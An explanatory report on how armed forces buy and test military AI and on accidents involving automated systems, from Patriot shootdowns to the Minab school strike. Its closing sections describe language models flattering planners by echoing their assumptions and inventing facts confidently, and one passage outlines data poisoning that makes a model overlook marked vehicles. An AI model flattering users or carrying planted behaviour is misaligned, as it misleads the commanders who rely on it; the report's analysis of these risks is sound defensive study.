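# How militaries can plan for artificial intelligence: buying it, testing it and managing the risks of relying on it

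## What is military AI, and how do forces normally buy and test equipment?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces use to plan, prepare or conduct operations. They use it in weapons, in intelligence and surveillance, in command and control, and in cyber and information operations. The term AI is broad. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, applies it to machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience or making predictions.

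AI is rarely a separate piece of equipment. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out that a single weapon may contain several AI components, such as one that combines sensor data and another that navigates. A force can therefore acquire AI inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that many units share.

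The Pentagon had 378 AI use cases in February 2026, officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO published the figure that October in *Artificial Intelligence*. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, so the count shows the variety of uses but little about their size. A chatbot for the whole workforce and a target recogniser for one type of drone could each count as one use case.

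In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its adoption of AI, the Super Intelligence Office. The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and the rules on security, acquisition and responsible use have not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that existing programmes and open calls to industry are continuing.

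### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Russia's V2U appears to be an example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use onboard sensors and AI to find, choose and strike a target with no radio link to an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

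The Pentagon also defines two related classes of weapon. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can carry out the whole attack while a person watches and can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon's class depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. By policy, then, they operate as semi-autonomous weapons, though they could serve as autonomous ones. A weapon can also be autonomous without recent AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous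 under the Pentagon's definition.

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends targets or plans, and formally leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project begun in 2017 to detect objects in imagery and video. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes it as a single interface that combines sensor and intelligence feeds, where users can identify targets, weigh responses and track results without switching programs. The software company Palantir is its main integrator. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped to identify and coordinate attacks on 13,000 targets over 38 days of strikes on Iran. That is an average of about 340 targets a day. The total comes from the official in charge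 of the programme and does not show how many of the recommendations were right.

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and commercial laboratories build nearly all of them. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task, such as running a scheduled search or an email campaign (Defense One, 2026). The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, uses agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials said the network does not select or strike targets on its own. That may not be true of every later system. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting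 doctrine, which the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it, envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it.

Office tools help with paperwork and administration. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil website opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the unclassified work that the ChatGPT version supports. Use has grown quickly. Over 1.6 million people tried the site in its first six months (CDAO, 2026), and in September Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. The Army also built a chatbot in under three months that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Goussac and Boulanin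 exclude this kind of use from "military AI" because most of it does not raise the questions under international law that operational uses do.

The categories overlap because "frontier model" describes a technology, while the other labels describe what a force does with it. The same model can summarise a travel policy and rank targets. An error rate that is tolerable for the summary may be too high for targeting, so a buyer has to classify a system by its use and cannot treat approval for office work as evidence that a model is fit for targeting.

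### How a system learns from data

Most AI that forces now buy uses machine learning. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A ballistic computer, for example, contains the equations for a shell's flight, and when it gives a wrong answer, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code. Nobody has managed to write such rules for spotting a tank in drone video, where the tank may be muddy, half under a tree or facing away. Engineers instead use a training process that derives the rules from examples.

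Suppose an army wants a model that finds tanks in drone images. People first collect many thousands of images and label each one "tank" or "no tank". The model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. During training, it gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a tank. A training program compares the score with the label and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the weights settle at values that give accurate scores. No person chose those values, and an engineer who reads them will not find a rule about tanks.

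A model can memorise its training images, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Engineers therefore hold back some images as test data and measure the finished model on those. They must keep the two sets strictly separate, because if neighbouring frames from one video end up in both, the test will include near-copies of training images and the score will be too high.

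Suppose the test data contain 1,000 images, of which 200 show a tank. The model flags 180 of those, and it also flags 40 of the 800 images without one, mostly tractors. It has found 90% of the tanks and raised a false alarm on 5% of the other images. The share of an operator's alerts that are real tanks depends heavily on how common tanks are. Over 10,000 images with only ten tanks in them, the same two rates produce nine correct finds and about 500 false alarms. The army can raise the score at which the model flags an image, which reduces false alarms but misses more tanks. Where to set that threshold is a military judgement about which error is worse. These figures describe performance on images like the ones in the test, and performance can drop sharply under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use.

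Frontier models learn in a broadly similar way, but from far larger and less selective material. GAO notes that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, often trains on text and images from the internet. The laboratory trains the model, and the armed force commonly receives it finished, without having seen the training data. The model's output is also harder to check, because a summary of an intelligence report can mislead in many ways, including by what it omits, whereas an image either contains a tank or does not.

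A machine-learning model has no faulty line of code to correct, so developers usually fix a fault by training the model further on better examples. Retraining changes weights throughout the model and can alter its behaviour on cases it used to get right, so the new version needs testing again.

### The six phases of buying

Procurement is how a force obtains the goods and services it needs. National systems differ a good deal, and a force may buy a finished product off the shelf or begin with years of joint research with a supplier. Goussac and Boulanin nonetheless identify six phases in a typical cycle, which the tank-finding model can illustrate.

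1. *Assessment of operational requirements.* The force identifies something it needs to do and cannot. Its analysts, for instance, cannot watch all the video that its drones send back.
2. *Specification of technical requirements.* Officials turn the need into measurable terms: what share of tanks the software must find, in what weather and terrain, with how many false alarms, and on what computer.
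3. *Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders.* The force surveys the market and invites companies to make offers.
4. *Evaluation, negotiation and selection.* Officials compare the offers, check the suppliers' claims as far as they can, bargain over terms and choose.
5. *Contract and delivery management.* The supplier builds or adapts the product. The force follows progress, tests what arrives, and accepts or rejects it.
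6. *Review.* The force examines whether the purchase met the original need, and uses the answer in the next round.

Higher-level decisions constrain all six phases. Defence strategies set out what kind of force a country wants, and budgets determine what it can afford. The formal decision points between phases are a large part of why the process is slow, but each lets officials stop a bad purchase. States also use procurement to carry out legal duties, such as the review of new weapons that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of states that have joined the protocol.

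### Developmental and operational testing

Test and evaluation measures whether a system meets its specification and does its job. US documents often use the abbreviation TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose.

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Engineers would run the tank-finding model on the held-back images, then on blurred and badly lit ones, and time it on the drone's processor. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for their mission. A drone crew would use the model in the field, under jamming, to look for vehicles whose drivers are trying to hide them. The testers would then check whether the brigade found more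 tanks, and found them sooner, than it did without the software.

A product can pass developmental tests and fail operational ones. For example, a crew may switch off software that meets a specification of 90% detection and 5% false alarms if it produces 500 false alarms for every nine tanks it finds. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

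### Where AI does not fit the process

Forces designed this process for complex hardware, and Goussac and Boulanin describe three ways in which AI strains it.

The most visible difference is timing. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. By contrast, witnesses from Palantir and Anduril told a committee of the British House of Commons that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Stanley said that approval to connect software to Pentagon networks, called an authority to operate, can take up to 18 months, although newer buying methods have cut the time needed to choose a vendor from months to days. In Ukraine, the enemy can counter an advantage from new AI within months. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in September that the new US command is meant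 to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology.

The gap is real, but comparing software with a stealth fighter exaggerates it, and both companies at the hearing stand to gain from faster purchasing. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes GAO's February 2022 observation that a first usable version may take longer for AI than for ordinary software, because of the need for data, training and testing. It is plausible to update an existing product in weeks or months, but much less plausible to gather and label images of an enemy's vehicles from scratch in that time.

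The second strain is that traditional procurement follows a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements early and each stage flows from the one before, while a machine-learning product changes with every round of data. Its makers often cannot tell what accuracy is achievable until they have trained it. In the 1980s Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" model for software, in which developers build a first version, learn from it and repeat the process. Britain made spiral development its default in 2024, with limits of three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. Some suppliers now offer AI as a service and update it continuously through the cloud, which complicates acceptance because a force may be running a later version than the one it tested and approved.

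The third strain is that engineers can infer less from tests of machine learning than from tests of conventional equipment. A wing that holds under loads of five and seven tonnes will also hold under six, but a model that recognises a tank in two photographs may miss it in a third that looks, to a person, like something halfway between them. Goussac and Boulanin contrast machine learning with aircraft and missiles, which behave deterministically, giving the same outputs for the same inputs and conditions, so that engineers can measure and repeat them. Taken literally, this contrast is too sharp, since an image model whose weights no longer change will also usually give the same image the same score. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system cannot do certain things, are difficult to apply to machine learning, so testers have to rely on simulations and trials that cover a small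 part of what the system will meet. When the model fails, its opacity makes the cause hard to trace.

A buyer can wait until an AI system meets the assurance standards that other equipment meets, or look for new measures that suit the technology. Goussac and Boulanin do not say which to choose. Waiting has drawbacks in wartime, and the value of a new measure depends on how strong the evidence is that it predicts performance in the field.

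### Two American policies of 2026

The US government has favoured speed in two documents that affect almost every stage of buying and testing. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the first, the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and ordered arrangements with suppliers to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and contract language permitting "any lawful use". He also started seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which in AI research means that a system's behaviour departs from what people intend.

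President Trump signed the second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, replaces a Biden-era memorandum known as NSM-25, and organises policy under the headings of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes and submit standard methods for testing AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) read it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, though under "assurance" the president also required rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

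## What has happened when forces relied on automated systems that erred?

Whether Hegseth is right that moving too slowly is the greater risk depends partly on how often automated systems cause accidents and how bad those accidents are. Armed forces have decades of experience with weapons that can fire automatically. Most of the older ones follow programmed rules and use no machine learning, but their accidents show where faults can arise. A machine may produce a wrong output, or an interface may present a correct output in a way that people misread. Training may not teach a crew when to doubt the machine, and commanders may set deadlines, rules or staffing levels that prevent anyone from checking it.

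### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses to shoot down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As the pilot began to descend, the crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their radar for an anti-radiation missile heading directly at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about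 a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile killed both airmen.

The error began in Patriot's computer, which identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, to fit the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the misclassification. Coalition aircraft also used simpler unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them at the battery.

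The crew's training made them less likely to catch the mistake. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

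Commanders had put the battery into action while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could contact headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

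Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the campaign, killing the pilot. The system's computer had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had by then introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but they did not prevent this second loss. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, notes that Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents. A person had to approve the shot, and approved firing on a track that the computer had misidentified. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew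 is in effect fully automated.

The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, but its public summary lists three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board's task force was puzzled that nobody had shown the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems did not share what their sensors detected, which could leave a Patriot battery isolated. Finally, Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks and were a poor match for this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

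Rare targets cause the same difficulty here as in the earlier tank example. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the task force estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure was likely to happen at some point. The two shootdowns were a tiny fraction of those observations but 2 of the 11 launches, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A supplier could truthfully quote either error rate, so a buyer needs to specify both.

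Patriot did succeed at the job the Army deployed it to do. It engaged all nine missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The task force therefore did not propose removing the automation. It recommended more operator oversight and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. The loss of the F/A-18 supports the need for those changes, because the Army had already tried to strengthen human control during the campaign.

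### USS Vincennes, and two ways of running similar weapons

The US Navy's counterpart to Patriot is Aegis, a ship-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles and guides weapons to them. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of USS Vincennes used it to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly indicated a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew misread the data and reported a military aircraft that was descending, which would fit an attack. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time. Intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

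*Machine Failing* (2024), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces both the Vincennes and Patriot cases to the stage when officials wrote the software requirements and to weak links between developers and users. It also covers USS John McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. The dispute over the Vincennes is partly about what counts as a software failure. Aegis met its written requirements in 1988, but if software also fails when users cannot reliably read it under stress, the display is a possible cause. It is hard to say how much a better display would have helped a crew who already expected an attack.

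Kahn and colleagues chose Patriot and Aegis for comparison because the two have very similar automatic functions. Both can identify a track, recommend an engagement, or fire without human input while a person watches and can stop them. The two services ran them differently:

| | Patriot (US Army) | Aegis (US Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred mode | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favoured decisions by sailors |
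| Identifying aircraft | Crews relied heavily on the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors took part and could identify a track manually even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills, with little exercise of judgement | Warnings that equipment such as IFF might be faulty, and stress on the sailors' own responsibility |

This is good evidence that an organisation can shape how far its people trust a machine. It is much weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because the comparison rests on three shootdowns in two wars, with no count of how often each kind of crew faced such a decision. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote also dates from 1991, so its warnings may reflect what the Navy learned from the Vincennes rather than how that crew had trained. Under the manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the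 correct IFF reply did not come. Much the same inference led a service that trusted automation far more to shoot down the Tornado and kill its crew.

### Anduril's drone boats and interceptor

Evidence on newer autonomous systems is thinner, since it comes mostly from journalists rather than published inquiries. In May 2025 the US Navy held an exercise off California with drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen boats failed, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to the company, adds that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats, and that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Personnel towed them to shore through the night, until nine the next morning. Sailors warned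 of safety violations and possible loss of life, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Machines are often designed to stop for safety when their software cannot continue, but a boat that stops in a busy exercise becomes an obstacle. In a test of other companies' boats, one vessel stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, as Reuters reported in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Testing either product alone could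 miss a fault in how the two work together.

Anduril had further problems that summer. In August, a test of Anvil, its small quadcopter for intercepting other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The U.S. Marine Corps, which uses an Anduril counter-drone system at its bases, has also reported testing Anvil in operationally realistic scenarios. A ground test damaged the engine of Fury, the company's uncrewed jet fighter, but the cause was mechanical and unrelated to the aircraft's autonomy.

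Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers are making progress and that the incidents do not point to an underlying flaw. This is a fair argument for the boats and the interceptor, because tests are meant to find faults, which do far less harm in a trial than in battle. It is less convincing for Ukraine, where the faults appeared in combat. TechCrunch reports that Ukrainian forces stopped using the company's drones in 2024 and have not fielded them since. A buyer could not tell from the public accounts whether there is an underlying flaw, because they omit how many trials took place, what caused each failure and whether the same fault returned after repair.

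### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), comes from anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October its leaders planned to withhold the investigators' report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

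The error began in US intelligence records, which listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images indicate that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and is years overdue for replacement.

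Before the war, personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

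No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school site. Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

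The officials said that, in the investigators' account, some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

No published official inquiry has established that AI caused the strike. The officials described an old human error that passed through the software and users who assumed the software would catch it, rather than a model that mistook a school for a barracks. It is not publicly known whether an algorithm or an officer made the school a first-day target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, which Maven included, apparently played no decisive role, although early reports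 had suggested that a chatbot selected the school. Later articles, including Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, repeat the officials' claims about over-reliance, so they are not independent confirmation. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

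If the officials are right, the reliance on Maven was what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation didn't alert them. The Patriot crews made errors of commission by following incorrect output. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no bad recommendation to question.

More automation might have helped in Minab. The people maintaining the record had left it wrong for almost a decade, and some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. But staff who know about an automatic check may look less carefully themselves. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, warns against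 relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, although NDTV reports that it is unclear whether the wording reflects lessons from Iran.

### Which lessons apply to machine learning

When real targets are rare, any classifier, however it was built, can produce more false alarms than correct detections. A person can correct its errors only with enough time and some evidence that the machine did not use. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and no wider air picture, and in Minab the note that could have saved the school was in a separate system. Adding a human approval step would not have supplied what was missing in either case.

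Scholars disagree about where accident prevention should start. "Normal accidents" theory holds that failures are unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. A rival school points to organisations such as the US nuclear navy, which have run hazardous technology safely through experience and discipline. *Machine Failing* argues that both schools start too late, citing a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that brittleness and opacity in AI weapons are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely set once it is fielded. The loss of the F/A-18 after new control measures supports this view. However, the contrast between the Army and the Navy suggests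 that training and doctrine still matter after delivery, so a force has reason to spend on them as well as on design.

The older cases are least useful as a guide to repair. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in its software had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists already knew the cause and had written a patch, but did not give it priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without a restart. In the Tornado case, too, investigators could read the classification criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A learned model has no such criteria to read or tighten, so its developers have to retrain and retest it.

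Retraining also complicates *Machine Failing*'s recommendation to develop software in short cycles with its users. The study's evidence includes Kessel Run, Air Force software developed this way and used by the military in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Early contact with users should help with machine learning as well, since it exposes confusing displays and unforeseen uses. But frequent updates may change the cases in which a model fails, so a crew's experience of when to doubt one version can mislead them about the next.

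## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in the field?

A test examines one version of a system, on a sample of cases, in conditions the testers chose. Concluding from it that the system will work in combat means arguing that the fielded version, the cases it meets and the conditions will be similar enough to those tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that a programme can complete every required test without anyone examining that argument.

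### New conditions and deliberate deception

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions, such as weather, terrain and jamming, in which testers have shown that it works. Distribution shift can take a system outside that range without warning. Suppose the developers of the tank-finding model described earlier used only summer footage of open farmland. Training may have given weight to dark shapes against pale stubble, or to fresh tracks in soil, because both often appeared in images labelled "tank". In January, snow covers the hull and the tracks, and the detection rate might fall from 90% to 50%. The held-back test images could not have revealed this, because they came from the same summer footage. The software may not flag the problem in use either, because it still scores every image and a wrong score can be high.

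A careful buyer can predict winter and ask for snow in the tests, but an enemy's adaptations are harder to foresee. Crews who lose tanks to drones add nets, cages or branches, and each change makes the vehicles look less like the training images. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training, partly through red-teaming, in which a team plays the enemy. This can show how a system performs in a wider range of conditions, though no team will think of everything.

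An enemy can exploit the same weakness on purpose by using decoys. Armies have long built dummy tanks to fool human observers, but a model relies on different cues, so a decoy may fool one and not the other. Researchers have printed patterns that look meaningless to people but cause an image classifier to report the wrong object. An enemy can also deceive the sensor itself, for example with false radar echoes. Deception makes the error rates that a supplier quotes less reliable. A false-alarm rate of 5% describes images encountered by chance, but an enemy with a captured copy of the software can search for cases it gets wrong and present only those.

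In data poisoning, someone adds false or altered examples to the training data, such as images in which vehicles with a certain marking are labelled "civilian lorry". The trained model then overlooks vehicles with that marking but performs normally on everything else. Ordinary test images do not contain the marking, so the test score stays high.

Buyers usually cannot inspect a frontier model's training data, which makes it hard for them to detect poisoning. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) encourages nuclear strategists to write more about restraint, partly because future models will learn from what they publish. A hostile government could also publish text to influence future models. Laboratory work has shown that poisoning and deceptive patterns are possible, but outsiders do not know how often either has succeeded against a fielded military system.

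### Lost links, updates and combined systems

Daniels advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none, because enemies will use jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons. Satellite-navigation signals are very faint at ground level, so a nearby jammer can drown them out. A drone that loses them can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error grows with time. It can also compare the ground below with stored images, but snow can make the two hard to match. A trial on a range with clear signals would not expose these problems.

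Decision-support systems fail less obviously. If a data feed stops, the map may keep showing the last reported positions, and a planner may mistake an hour-old picture for a current one.

AI also helps counter jamming. As Daniels notes, an autonomous system can keep tracking a target after losing contact with its operator. But a weapon that relies on a supervisor must either stop or continue unsupervised when the link fails, and the unit needs a fallback plan whichever the designers choose.

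Test results stop being a reliable guide to performance in the field once an update changes the system. Suppose the test images show 200 tanks, 180 in the open and 20 under nets. The old model finds 164 of those in the open and 16 of those under nets, or 90% overall. After retraining, it finds 178 in the open and 8 under nets. The overall rate has risen to 93%, so the supplier can truthfully report an improvement, but detection under nets has halved from 80% to 40%. A unit whose enemy uses nets would be worse off. Chupilkin (2026) points out in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* that commercial suppliers can also change a model without notice.

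AI agents can change without an update, because many store information from earlier tasks and use it in later ones. Richard and colleagues therefore argue that an agent with a memory is a different system for testing purposes from one week to the next. Small errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot correct itself will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

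Other failures appear only when systems work together. Richard and colleagues note that two components can produce outputs that are each valid but conflict. People made this kind of error in 2003, when they set procedures for returning aircraft without accounting for where the Patriot batteries stood. An agent planning air routes and another positioning air defences could repeat the error much faster, leaving people less time to notice. The drone boats that collided had a similar weakness in how vessel and software worked together. Richard and colleagues base their argument on a review of 240 documented testing practices, so they can show where the reasoning from tests is weak but not how often systems fail in the field. They also cover agents but leave out simpler machine learning such as image recognition.

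### How a whole fleet can fail at once

Conventional equipment also has design faults that affect every unit, but software is easy to copy exactly, so every drone with the same model has the same blind spots. In an invented example, a force launches 100 drones on each mission, and on average 2% of them fail. In one fleet the failures are independent, like loose wires. In the other, all the drones share a hidden flaw, and they fail together on the 2% of missions where something triggers it, such as a certain kind of jamming.

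| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per mission | 2 drones | 2 drones |
| Missions with no losses | 13% | 98% |
| Missions with ten or more losses | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 2%, with all 100 drones lost |

The fleet with the shared flaw looks better almost every time it flies. If the force tries it on 50 missions, there is a 36% chance that the condition that triggers the flaw never occurs and the trial ends with a perfect record. Testing in more varied conditions would help, but flying more drones on each mission would not, because they would all meet the same conditions.

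A commander can plan for the loss of two drones by sending a few spares, but spares with the same flaw will fail with the rest. The 2% is also an average over conditions that arise by chance. An enemy who discovers what triggers the flaw can create that condition on every mission. Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, since they have both loose wires and shared software. Similarly, if many headquarters staffs use one language model, they may all receive the same bad advice on the same day.

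### How language models mislead planners

A language model builds its answer piece by piece from patterns in its training text, without checking the result against the world. A planner who asks for a bridge's weight limit may receive a plausible figure whether or not any document contains it. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that invented facts are a particular problem in long sessions and that models routinely present them with high confidence.

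Omissions may be harder to catch than inventions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that a model cannot tell when relevant context is missing, and a summary that leaves out the one dissenting report gives its reader no sign of the gap. Developers can reduce invention by having the software base its answers on documents it retrieves. The answers are then only as reliable as the documents. An outdated record like the one in Minab would still produce an error, and the software would cite that record as its source.

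Models also tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe. One likely cause is training in which people rate answers, since people often prefer to hear that they are right. If an officer asks how to exploit the enemy's coming retreat, the model may produce a competent plan that doesn't address whether the enemy is about to retreat. A commander may then mistake the plan for a second opinion, even though it mostly repeats the officer's assumption.

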